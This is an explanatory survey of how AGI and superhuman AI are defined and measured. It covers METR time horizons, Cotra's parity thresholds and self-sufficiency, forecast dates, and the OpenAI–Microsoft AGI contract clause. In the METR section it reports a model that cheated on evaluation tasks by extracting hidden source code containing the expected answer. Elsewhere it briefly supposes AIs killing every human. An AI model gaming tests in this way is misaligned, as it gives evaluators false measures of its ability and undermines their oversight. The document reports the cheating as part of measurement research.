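Ngo added a second variable, the number of people, to describe systems beyond the top stage. A (*t*,*n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*. When he thinks about superintelligence, he usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run that comparison, since 8 billion people have never worked together on anything, but a tester could compare a system with a smaller group, such as five engineers who have a week.

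Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. He roughly guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, expected growth to speed up instead. He guessed 100 seconds for 2025, 2,000 seconds for 2026 and no limit from 2027.

### How Ngo's predictions for 2025 turned out

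Ngo also listed things he thought neural networks would probably be able to do by the end of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a full assessment of the list, but there is enough evidence to judge some of it.

Ngo's predictions about creative work look too optimistic. He predicted that AI would generate coherent five-minute films. In August 2026, Cotra looked for a four-minute video with two characters and a simple plot, made by AI from a one-paragraph prompt, but found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around (*hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Ngo didn't require a single prompt, so a film that a person had assembled from AI clips might fulfill his prediction. He also predicted prize-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books. Cotra still considered AI agents' writing poor in August 2026, although she was referring to research papers.

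He was more accurate about software. He expected AI to design, code and distribute whole apps without help, except the most complex ones, and agents did become useful for substantial programming projects around the end of 2025. But he also predicted that AI would beat any human on *any* computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. A single exception makes that false, and Legg was still describing basic visual mistakes in late 2025.

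Ngo expected the best humans to remain better than AI at writing novels, doing manual work, making scientific breakthroughs and sticking to a plan for several days. These predictions held up well. In January 2026, AI agents still couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, according to Cotra.

Ngo had given each prediction only a better-than-even chance, so some misses were likely. But he had already allowed extra time for strict graders. He thought most of the list would take about two years, and the deadline was two and three-quarter years away. *2025 in AI predictions*, which doesn't cover Ngo's list, found that most of the predictions it graded had also overestimated progress, but noted that people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to be optimists.

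### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring *t*. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times as the task lengths. AI models then attempt the same tasks. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, defines a time horizon of *T* at *R*% to mean that a model succeeds on average at *R*% of the tasks that take people time *T*.

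GPT-4's 50% horizon was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which means horizons grow tenfold about every 13 months. Progress on software tasks has therefore been faster than Ngo's guess of tenfold growth every 18 months.

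A model can have a 16-hour horizon without being a 16-hour AGI. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, while METR has mainly tested software. A *t*-AGI must also do better than most experts, whereas a model in METR's tests only has to complete the task half the time.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is about five and a half times as long. If both horizons double every four months, a typical model's 80% horizon takes about ten months to reach today's 50% horizon. An employer who needs a 99% success rate would have to wait longer.

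Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one. A model tends to be able to do some two-hour tasks and unable to do others, so repeated attempts may not help much.

Greenblatt also found that the type of task matters at least as much as its length. On software engineering tasks that are easy to check and don't need new ideas, he estimated that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's figures. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he thought they were two or three times shorter than METR's figures. The same model's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of task.

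The long horizons come from repeated testing and fixing. When a program is easy to check, an AI can spend weeks writing its own tests, running them and fixing whatever fails, so an early bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt gave AI agents an hour or two of written guidance on two large software projects, and they completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and he sometimes had to tell them to keep going. He expected AI to have 50% horizons of years to decades on tasks like these at the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days.

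In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that ordinary work is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. He reports that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's real internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His data comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures. But the finding is consistent with Greenblatt's, and it is a strong reason not to assume that an AI can be handed jobs as long as its benchmark horizon.

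The measurements have also become less stable. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success credits the model for cheating, but counting it as a failure may overlook its ability to do the task without cheating.

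METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has to take a person very long, so length was probably not the main obstacle.

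### The years behind a quick answer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objected to Ngo's scheme soon after it appeared. He pointed out that it times experts only from when they see the task, which leaves out everything they learned beforehand. Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, could answer questions in one second that no AI of 2023 could answer at all, because he had spent decades developing his intuitions.

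Byrnes had a similar experience when he spent a month or two working out how a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, would behave. Afterwards, if a colleague suggested a weaker laser, he could immediately list the effects on performance and some ways to deal with them. By Ngo's measure, his answer took seconds. But he could answer only because of those weeks of work, and nobody had written about anything like this lidar on the internet.

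Byrnes preferred to ask how long it would take to train a bright graduate to do the task. For a language model, he would imagine a graduate who had read the whole internet. Ngo replied that this measure had problems too, since AI still couldn't do many things a graduate can do with no training.

Ngo also thought that questions about one expert's latest project were an unfair sample, because GPT-4 would know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't. Spending a month designing a new lidar is a one-month task, and Ngo's scheme already predicts that only a 1-month AGI could do it.

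This defends the definition, which requires only "most" tasks, so a few specialist questions can't decide the result. It is less helpful to an employer, because much skilled work consists of quick decisions by people who have spent years in one place, such as a nurse who can see that a regular patient is getting worse. METR's task lengths have the same problem. A programmer may need ten minutes to fix a fault in code she wrote, while an equally skilled newcomer needs an hour.

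Byrnes's second point has held up better. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new lidar might each take a person a month, but he thought language models would soon be able to do the first and would never do the second without new algorithms. Ngo accepted that tasks of equal length would not all become possible at once, but expected them to become possible closer together than people would otherwise think. Greenblatt's figures suggest a wide spread even among software tasks.

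The "never" looks harder to defend. Cotra noted that by August 2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Answering an open question is easier than building the kind of new field Byrnes had in mind, but it still requires ideas that aren't on the internet.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's scheme defines stages by the effect of removing humans, not by measuring tasks. She had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The 25% was arbitrary, so in a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she looked for more natural thresholds.

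She starts with farming. If nobody could do any farm work, the tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. If the machines disappeared instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because each depends on the other: people use the machines, and the machines don't run without people. So machines can be extremely valuable even if they can't produce anything alone.

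*Adequacy* is the first point at which the machines in an industry can produce something without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs does more damage than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output goes up when the people leave. Chess has reached supremacy, since someone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would use computers alone.

Suppose a research group finishes 100 projects a year with people and AIs working together. The figures below are invented, and the total stays at 100 to make the stages easier to compare.

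| Stage | People and AIs | AIs alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 3 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 102 | 10 |

At parity, the group would lose 70 projects if it fired the people and 75 if it switched off the AIs. The people are still very useful, and they may be much better than the AIs at some parts of the work. AI can reach parity without being able to do everything a researcher can do, because parity measures the value of AI labour as a whole.

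This avoids having to choose a reference group or a list of tasks, but the size of the loss depends on what replaces the missing AIs and how long the people have to adjust. Greenblatt specifies that the company would go back to the AI of 2020. A company whose staff had forgotten how to program without AI might reach parity sooner than one with the same AI and better-trained staff.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody will remove the humans to find out. Cotra expects adequacy in AI research to be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely keep it going. A company is just as unlikely to fire everyone to test whether it has reached parity. People therefore have to use other evidence to estimate the losses.

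METR collected some of the best evidence in a study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

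Taken at face value, these figures suggest that if the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be roughly 1.2, a loss of 40%. Removing AI entirely would slow the pace more, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions. Removing the people would therefore probably slow the pace by far more than 40%, which puts the company below parity.

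In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Cotra's reaction to the study, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns the speed of research rather than parity with humans, so a company could cross it while still depending completely on its staff.

### Cotra's dates for AI research and AI production

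Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, two industries that she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

When she wrote the post, she thought that AI agents working without people would get stuck and research would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, but would not have been very surprised to learn that it had already arrived. Parity might take another couple of years, followed by supremacy within a year. Greenblatt gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. His own are early 2031 and late 2034, although his version of parity in production also includes the ability to win wars.

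The short gaps depend on a feedback loop. Cotra argues that at parity, AI companies would effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands. These researchers would develop AIs that learn new skills, such as operating robots and running mines, from far less data. Production would then depend mostly on building enough robots.

The weak point is that a million researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. Greenblatt notes that most research at AI companies requires either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ones to run. He thought AI was at least several years from matching the best human experts at using expensive resources well. If that is the bottleneck, research output will grow much less than the number of researchers.

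The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median time between the two events. Greenblatt's median for the time between research parity and an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything is about 1.75 years, yet his median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart. These figures are consistent because medians don't generally add up. Suppose that each of two steps independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both are quick, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Subtracting the first step's median from that total gives ten years for the second step, even though its median is one year.

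### AI that needs nobody

In January 2026, Cotra proposed another milestone, a *self-sufficient* AI population, in a Planned Obsolescence post that also disputed a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Such a population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is close to adequacy in AI production, but self-sufficiency also requires the population to be able to keep growing.

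The AIs would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. At first they could increase their numbers by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. That would mean mining quartz, refining it into silicon, making chips and building new power stations. They would also have to invent replacements for materials that ran out.

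The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Unlike Morris and colleagues' levels, it does not count unused potential, so a highly capable AI in a world with few robots would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. She chose the milestone partly because AIs that killed every human before reaching it would not survive either.

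Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it will take far longer, with a median estimate of 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening. They explain their reasons in their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

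Lee's main argument is that robots' bodies fall short of human ones. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to a fragile object. The body also repairs itself and can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. Cotra replied that factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are not very useful mainly because they have bad brains, which better AI would fix. But she also said she wanted to know why nobody had built a good robotic hand, which suggests she takes the objection seriously.

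Lee also expects the last part of the work to be the slowest to automate. When he visited a company that makes simple delivery robots, he thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. He thinks that in most jobs it will be cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95% to 99% of the work and pay a person to do the rest. Those people would be scattered across the world, because workplaces such as a mine in Chile need someone on site.

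His third objection concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The profit argument is stronger for the chip factories than for their thousands of small suppliers, where automation would make less money.

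Cotra allows for a path without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AIs might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee agreed that smart enough AI would probably find some solution, but thought it could take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly superhuman intelligence could produce new technology, and today's robots provide little evidence about that.

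Cotra and Lee agreed that the milestone could be made more gradual by counting how many people the AI population needs. Cotra guesses that the number is now tens of millions. Lee thinks AI could run a society of people who follow instructions through earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people, though he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough. Nobody has done the count yet, but a number that fell from year to year would show progress long before it reached zero.

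### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, combines both approaches. Its first milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone marks parity with humans in one kind of work. Later milestones, which compare AI with people, include a superhuman AI researcher and *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI). TED-AI, which the group also calls AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence.

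Two of the group's forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, regularly publish their dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's next update, in August 2026, made the dates slightly earlier. According to a comment on a copy of that forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is less than two and a half years away, which means by about early 2029.

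In December 2025, Lifland published dates for the highest stages from a run of the group's model, with every setting at his median estimate. The run put the automated coder in May 2031, the superhuman researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. He has since moved his date for the automated coder earlier.

Since August, the forecasters have set their dates by assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If a government slowed it down, the milestones would come later, but that would not mean the forecasters were wrong.

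The group originally predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's trend, but it wasn't clear what time horizon such an AI would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group is unsure whether any finite horizon is the right threshold.

The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. An automated coder would then arrive in May 2028.

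Small changes in these estimates move the date considerably. It is late 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and spring 2030 if uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

His faster estimate of the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic employees, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. The first figure came from especially heavy users of the company's coding tool, so the two groups differed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported speedups of up to 12 times, but METR's later study of the company treated these polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and making one person faster does not speed up a whole company by as much.

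The forecasters also extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and compare actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. They judge that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement gives the forecast some support, but the three methods are less independent than they look, because each required the forecasters to decide what level of the measure corresponds to an automated coder. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. If Naam is right that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than on benchmarks, the time-horizon method is affected most.

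## OpenAI's definition, its five levels and the Microsoft contract

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by its value to the company that uses it, and OpenAI's definition of AGI also concerns the value of work. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For several years this definition mattered legally, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the two companies different rights before and after AGI.

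### What the charter's definition requires

"Highly autonomous" excludes AI that does well only when a person supervises it. A program that reads X-rays more accurately than most radiologists isn't autonomous if a radiologist still has to choose the images, notice when one is blurred and decide what to tell the patient. The charter doesn't specify how long a system must work alone, or whether it may ask for help, as human employees do.

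"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all jobs, hours worked or wages. "Economically valuable work" includes roofing and cleaning as well as office work. It leaves out unpaid work, so looking after a toddler counts if a paid nanny does it but not if the parents do.

An invented economy with four kinds of work shows how much depends on these words:

| Kind of work | Share of workers | Share of wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
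|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | 45% | 30% | No |
| Routine office work | 25% | 20% | Yes, working alone |
| Professional desk work | 20% | 35% | Only with supervision |
| Teaching and managing people | 10% | 15% | No |

Working alone, the AI outperforms people at work that accounts for 25% of workers and 20% of wages, so it isn't AGI. If people can supervise it, the figures rise to 45% of workers and 55% of wages. The AI is then AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by workers.

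Leaving out physical work makes less difference. The AI working alone would still cover only 45% of the remaining workers and 29% of their wages. With both changes, it covers about 80% on either measure, which counts as "most" unless the word means something like 90%.

The value of work also changes when machines take it over. Suppose people earn $100 for all the work in an economy, and AI then takes over $60 of it at a tenth of the price. AI now does 60% of the work at the old prices, but only 13% at the new ones ($6 out of $46). If the definition uses current prices, a task counts for less once AI does it for less money, so AI might never do "most" of the work.

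The charter doesn't specify which humans AGI must outperform, so Morris and colleagues had to judge for themselves which of their levels the definition fits best, and they chose Exceptional. Paraphrases of the definition often make it easier to meet. Fortune (2025) describes it as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks "as well or better than a human". That version leaves out physical work and autonomy, and it lets a system qualify by matching a human.

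OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses a much looser definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that only answers questions could meet that standard without doing anyone's job.

### Five levels of activity

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale for tracking progress towards AGI. The descriptions below combine Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) with a summary by PYMNTS, a business news site.

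| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with inventions |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation |

News reports disagree about how demanding some levels are. Axios describes level 2 as human-level problem-solving and doesn't mention a doctorate. It describes level 4 as AI that can aid in invention, while The Decoder says the AI can make inventions. A good search engine can aid an inventor, so Axios's wording excludes very little.

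DeepMind's levels depend on how many skilled people a system outperforms. OpenAI's depend on the kind of activity the system carries out, and only level 2 is defined by comparison with a particular group of people. Most of OpenAI's levels therefore have no clear standard of quality. For example, an agent that spends three days arranging a conference but books it in the wrong city would still meet the requirement of acting for its user for several days.

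The order of the levels is also questionable. A program that designs new drugs can help with an invention without being able to hold a conversation or work for days unsupervised. The scale mixes capability with autonomy, which Morris and colleagues kept separate, so a company could move from level 2 to level 3 by giving the same model more freedom to act.

How capable an AI must be to reach Level 5 depends heavily on which organisation's work it has to do. A window-cleaning firm with two employees and Toyota are both organisations. An AI that could do all of Toyota's work would far exceed any individual, so the top of the scale is closer to superintelligence than to human level.

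None of the five levels is called AGI, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. The Decoder matched the charter's definition to level 5, but the two correspond only roughly. An AI might be able to run a translation agency, and so do the work of an organisation, but still be worse than people at most jobs. Another might outperform people at most individual jobs but be unable to coordinate those jobs well enough to run a company.

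### The automated research intern

When OpenAI introduced the scale, it placed itself at level 1 and thought it was approaching level 2. Its main claim about its progress in September 2026 was that it had reached an "automated research intern", a stage that isn't on the scale. OpenAI announced this in *Research acceleration*, based on its own measurements. It defines the stage as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

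The definition of an "intern" measures tasks by how long they would take a *skilled* researcher, not a student. The system is like an intern in that someone else decides what it should work on, and it also needs a lot of help. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, so a success rate that includes those tasks measures what people and agents can do together.

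On the five-level scale, the intern falls somewhere between an agent (level 3) and an innovator (level 4). Its tasks are about as long as those at level 3, and its research might contribute to inventions, but level 3 implies more independence than it has. It is much further from meeting the charter's definition of AGI, because it works under direction in one occupation.

AI research matters to OpenAI because the company expects AI that does this work to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Its next target is a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would "define what that means" when the time comes. If so, OpenAI will choose the standard at about the same time as it judges whether it has met it.

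### The exception in the 2019 contract

The charter's definition had legal consequences from July 2019, when Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it needed money for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to.

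The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that meets the charter's standard for work. Read literally, the contract requires one system to do most economically valuable work, while a collection of specialised programs could satisfy the charter, which says "systems".

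OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but lose access to the most valuable one. OpenAI could sell the new system elsewhere or keep it off the market, and its board could put the charter's promise to benefit all of humanity ahead of the interests of Microsoft, its largest investor.

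In 2019, Microsoft thought it was giving up very little by agreeing to the exception. The Information reports that its executives had few reservations because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that its finance chief, Amy Hood, thought the real money would come from OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

### A test based on profit

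Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and by then AGI no longer seemed so fanciful. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a later report in The Information that an undisclosed agreement from that year set a financial test for AGI. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

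The maximum dates from 2019, when OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. In the reported agreement, AGI therefore meant roughly the point at which OpenAI could afford to pay its investors that maximum.

This is a sensible way to protect an investor but a poor way to define AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, such as ad-targeting software. If several companies built equally capable general systems, competition might push prices so low that none of them earned that much, and then none of the systems would count as AGI by this test.

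The test made a declaration of AGI much less useful to OpenAI, which was not yet profitable, and gave Microsoft time to recover its money before losing access. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concludes that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

The amount may also have been rising. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) cites planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft set a $92 billion target for the roughly $13 billion it had invested. California Insider adds that the target would grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Even without inflation, four increases of 20% would take it to about $191 billion. If the threshold for AGI rose with the investors' maximum, OpenAI could have been further from meeting it each year despite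 rapid progress.

### Bargaining over the clause

The profit test didn't end the dispute, because the reported wording required systems *able* to generate the profits, a forecast the companies could disagree about. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that such a benchmark was possible, and Microsoft wanted to remove the clause. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

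OpenAI could threaten to cut off Microsoft's access to its future models, but Microsoft also had leverage. GeekWire found that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A large financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on finishing the change by the end of the year.

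OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would support its new structure and hold about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. By OpenAI's account, the panel could reject a premature claim but couldn't declare AGI if OpenAI chose not to, whereas GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself.

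The announcement names no panellists and doesn't state which definition they would use. It does list what would have changed once they verified AGI:

- **Exclusivity:** Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Azure would no longer be the only cloud service offering OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to run its models.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI would no longer have to share its revenue with Microsoft.
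- **Research methods:** Microsoft would lose its rights to the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models. These rights would end in 2030 anyway.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, which removed its greatest risk under the 2019 contract. It also gained the right to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would be subject to limits on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI, so a declaration would benefit Microsoft slightly.

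Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would also have offset part of the lost revenue. If OpenAI kept $100 that it would otherwise have paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's value might rise by up to $100. About $27 of that would belong to Microsoft, leaving it with a net loss of around $73. OpenAI's other shareholders would gain the most from a verified declaration of AGI.

### The end of the clause

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) listed the new terms on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology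 progress", up to a total cap.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as ending the clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. This is very probably right about revenue and exclusivity, but the announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, so it is unclear whether those could still end early.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who would decide | What AGI would change |
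|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Charter's definition, applied to one system | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | Not reported | Microsoft loses access, but only once OpenAI can afford to pay its investors in full |
| October 2025 | Not given in the announcement | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights end |
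| April 2026 | None mentioned | Nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

OpenAI could now use other cloud providers without proving it had built AGI. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, but it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end its income from OpenAI.

Musk's lawsuit did little to clarify the definition of AGI. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, which the charter states in terms of AGI. But the judge told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", and she barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail. The Information describes AGI as ever-present in the trial but rarely discussed directly.

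### How Altman's use of the term changed

In the joint press release of July 2019, Altman said the creation of AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", which describes a single event. The contract announced the same day also had to treat it as a single event, because Microsoft's rights would change when AGI was created.

By 2024 Altman no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. In March 2025, OpenAI similarly described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". A few months later, he and Pachocki said they would rather aim for an automated researcher than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The Decoder objects that the term was still useful enough for companies to base deals worth billions of dollars on it.

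A simple explanation for the change is that AI had improved gradually and unevenly, so it had become harder to pick out one moment as the arrival of AGI. The contract seems a less likely explanation. Altman made the August remark about a month before the companies signed a preliminary agreement, but OpenAI's leverage depended on being able to declare AGI, and calling the term useless would have weakened that leverage.

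Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that they place less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter did and more on AI's present effects. The term still appears in the principles, where OpenAI says it expects to work at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. To apply that commitment, someone would have to decide which companies are building AGI, and the charter's definition would not settle that.

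## The superhuman stages: better than one expert, every human or all of humanity

"Superhuman" can mean better than most experts, better than the best human at each task, better than a large organisation, or better than all of humanity working together. An AI that could do the work of a whole organisation, the top level of OpenAI's scale, would be superhuman in a much stronger sense than one that beats the best engineer at designing a wing.

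### Four thresholds

Designing an airliner shows how far apart these stages are. Suppose 10,000 engineers need eight years to design one, which is 80,000 person-years of work.

- **Better than most experts:** The AI designs a better wing than nine in ten wing designers. The manufacturer still gives its hardest problems to the other tenth.
- **Better than the best human at each task:** The AI beats the best wing designer, the best engine designer, the best landing-gear specialist and so on, through perhaps hundreds of specialities. One person who is better at any of them keeps it below the threshold. DeepMind's top level, better than all humans, also compares AI with individuals.
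- **Better than a large organisation:** The AI designs the whole aircraft. No engineer can do that alone, so beating every engineer isn't enough. An AI that did so while working five times as fast as they do would still need 16,000 years.
- **Better than humanity working together:** The AI outdoes every manufacturer, supplier and university at once, along with anyone else they could recruit. Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI has to meet this standard in almost every field.

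An AI that is better than one expert needs more skill to become better than every human. To then outperform humanity as a whole, it mostly needs to do more work and coordinate that work better, which it might achieve without becoming any smarter.

### Bostrom's definition

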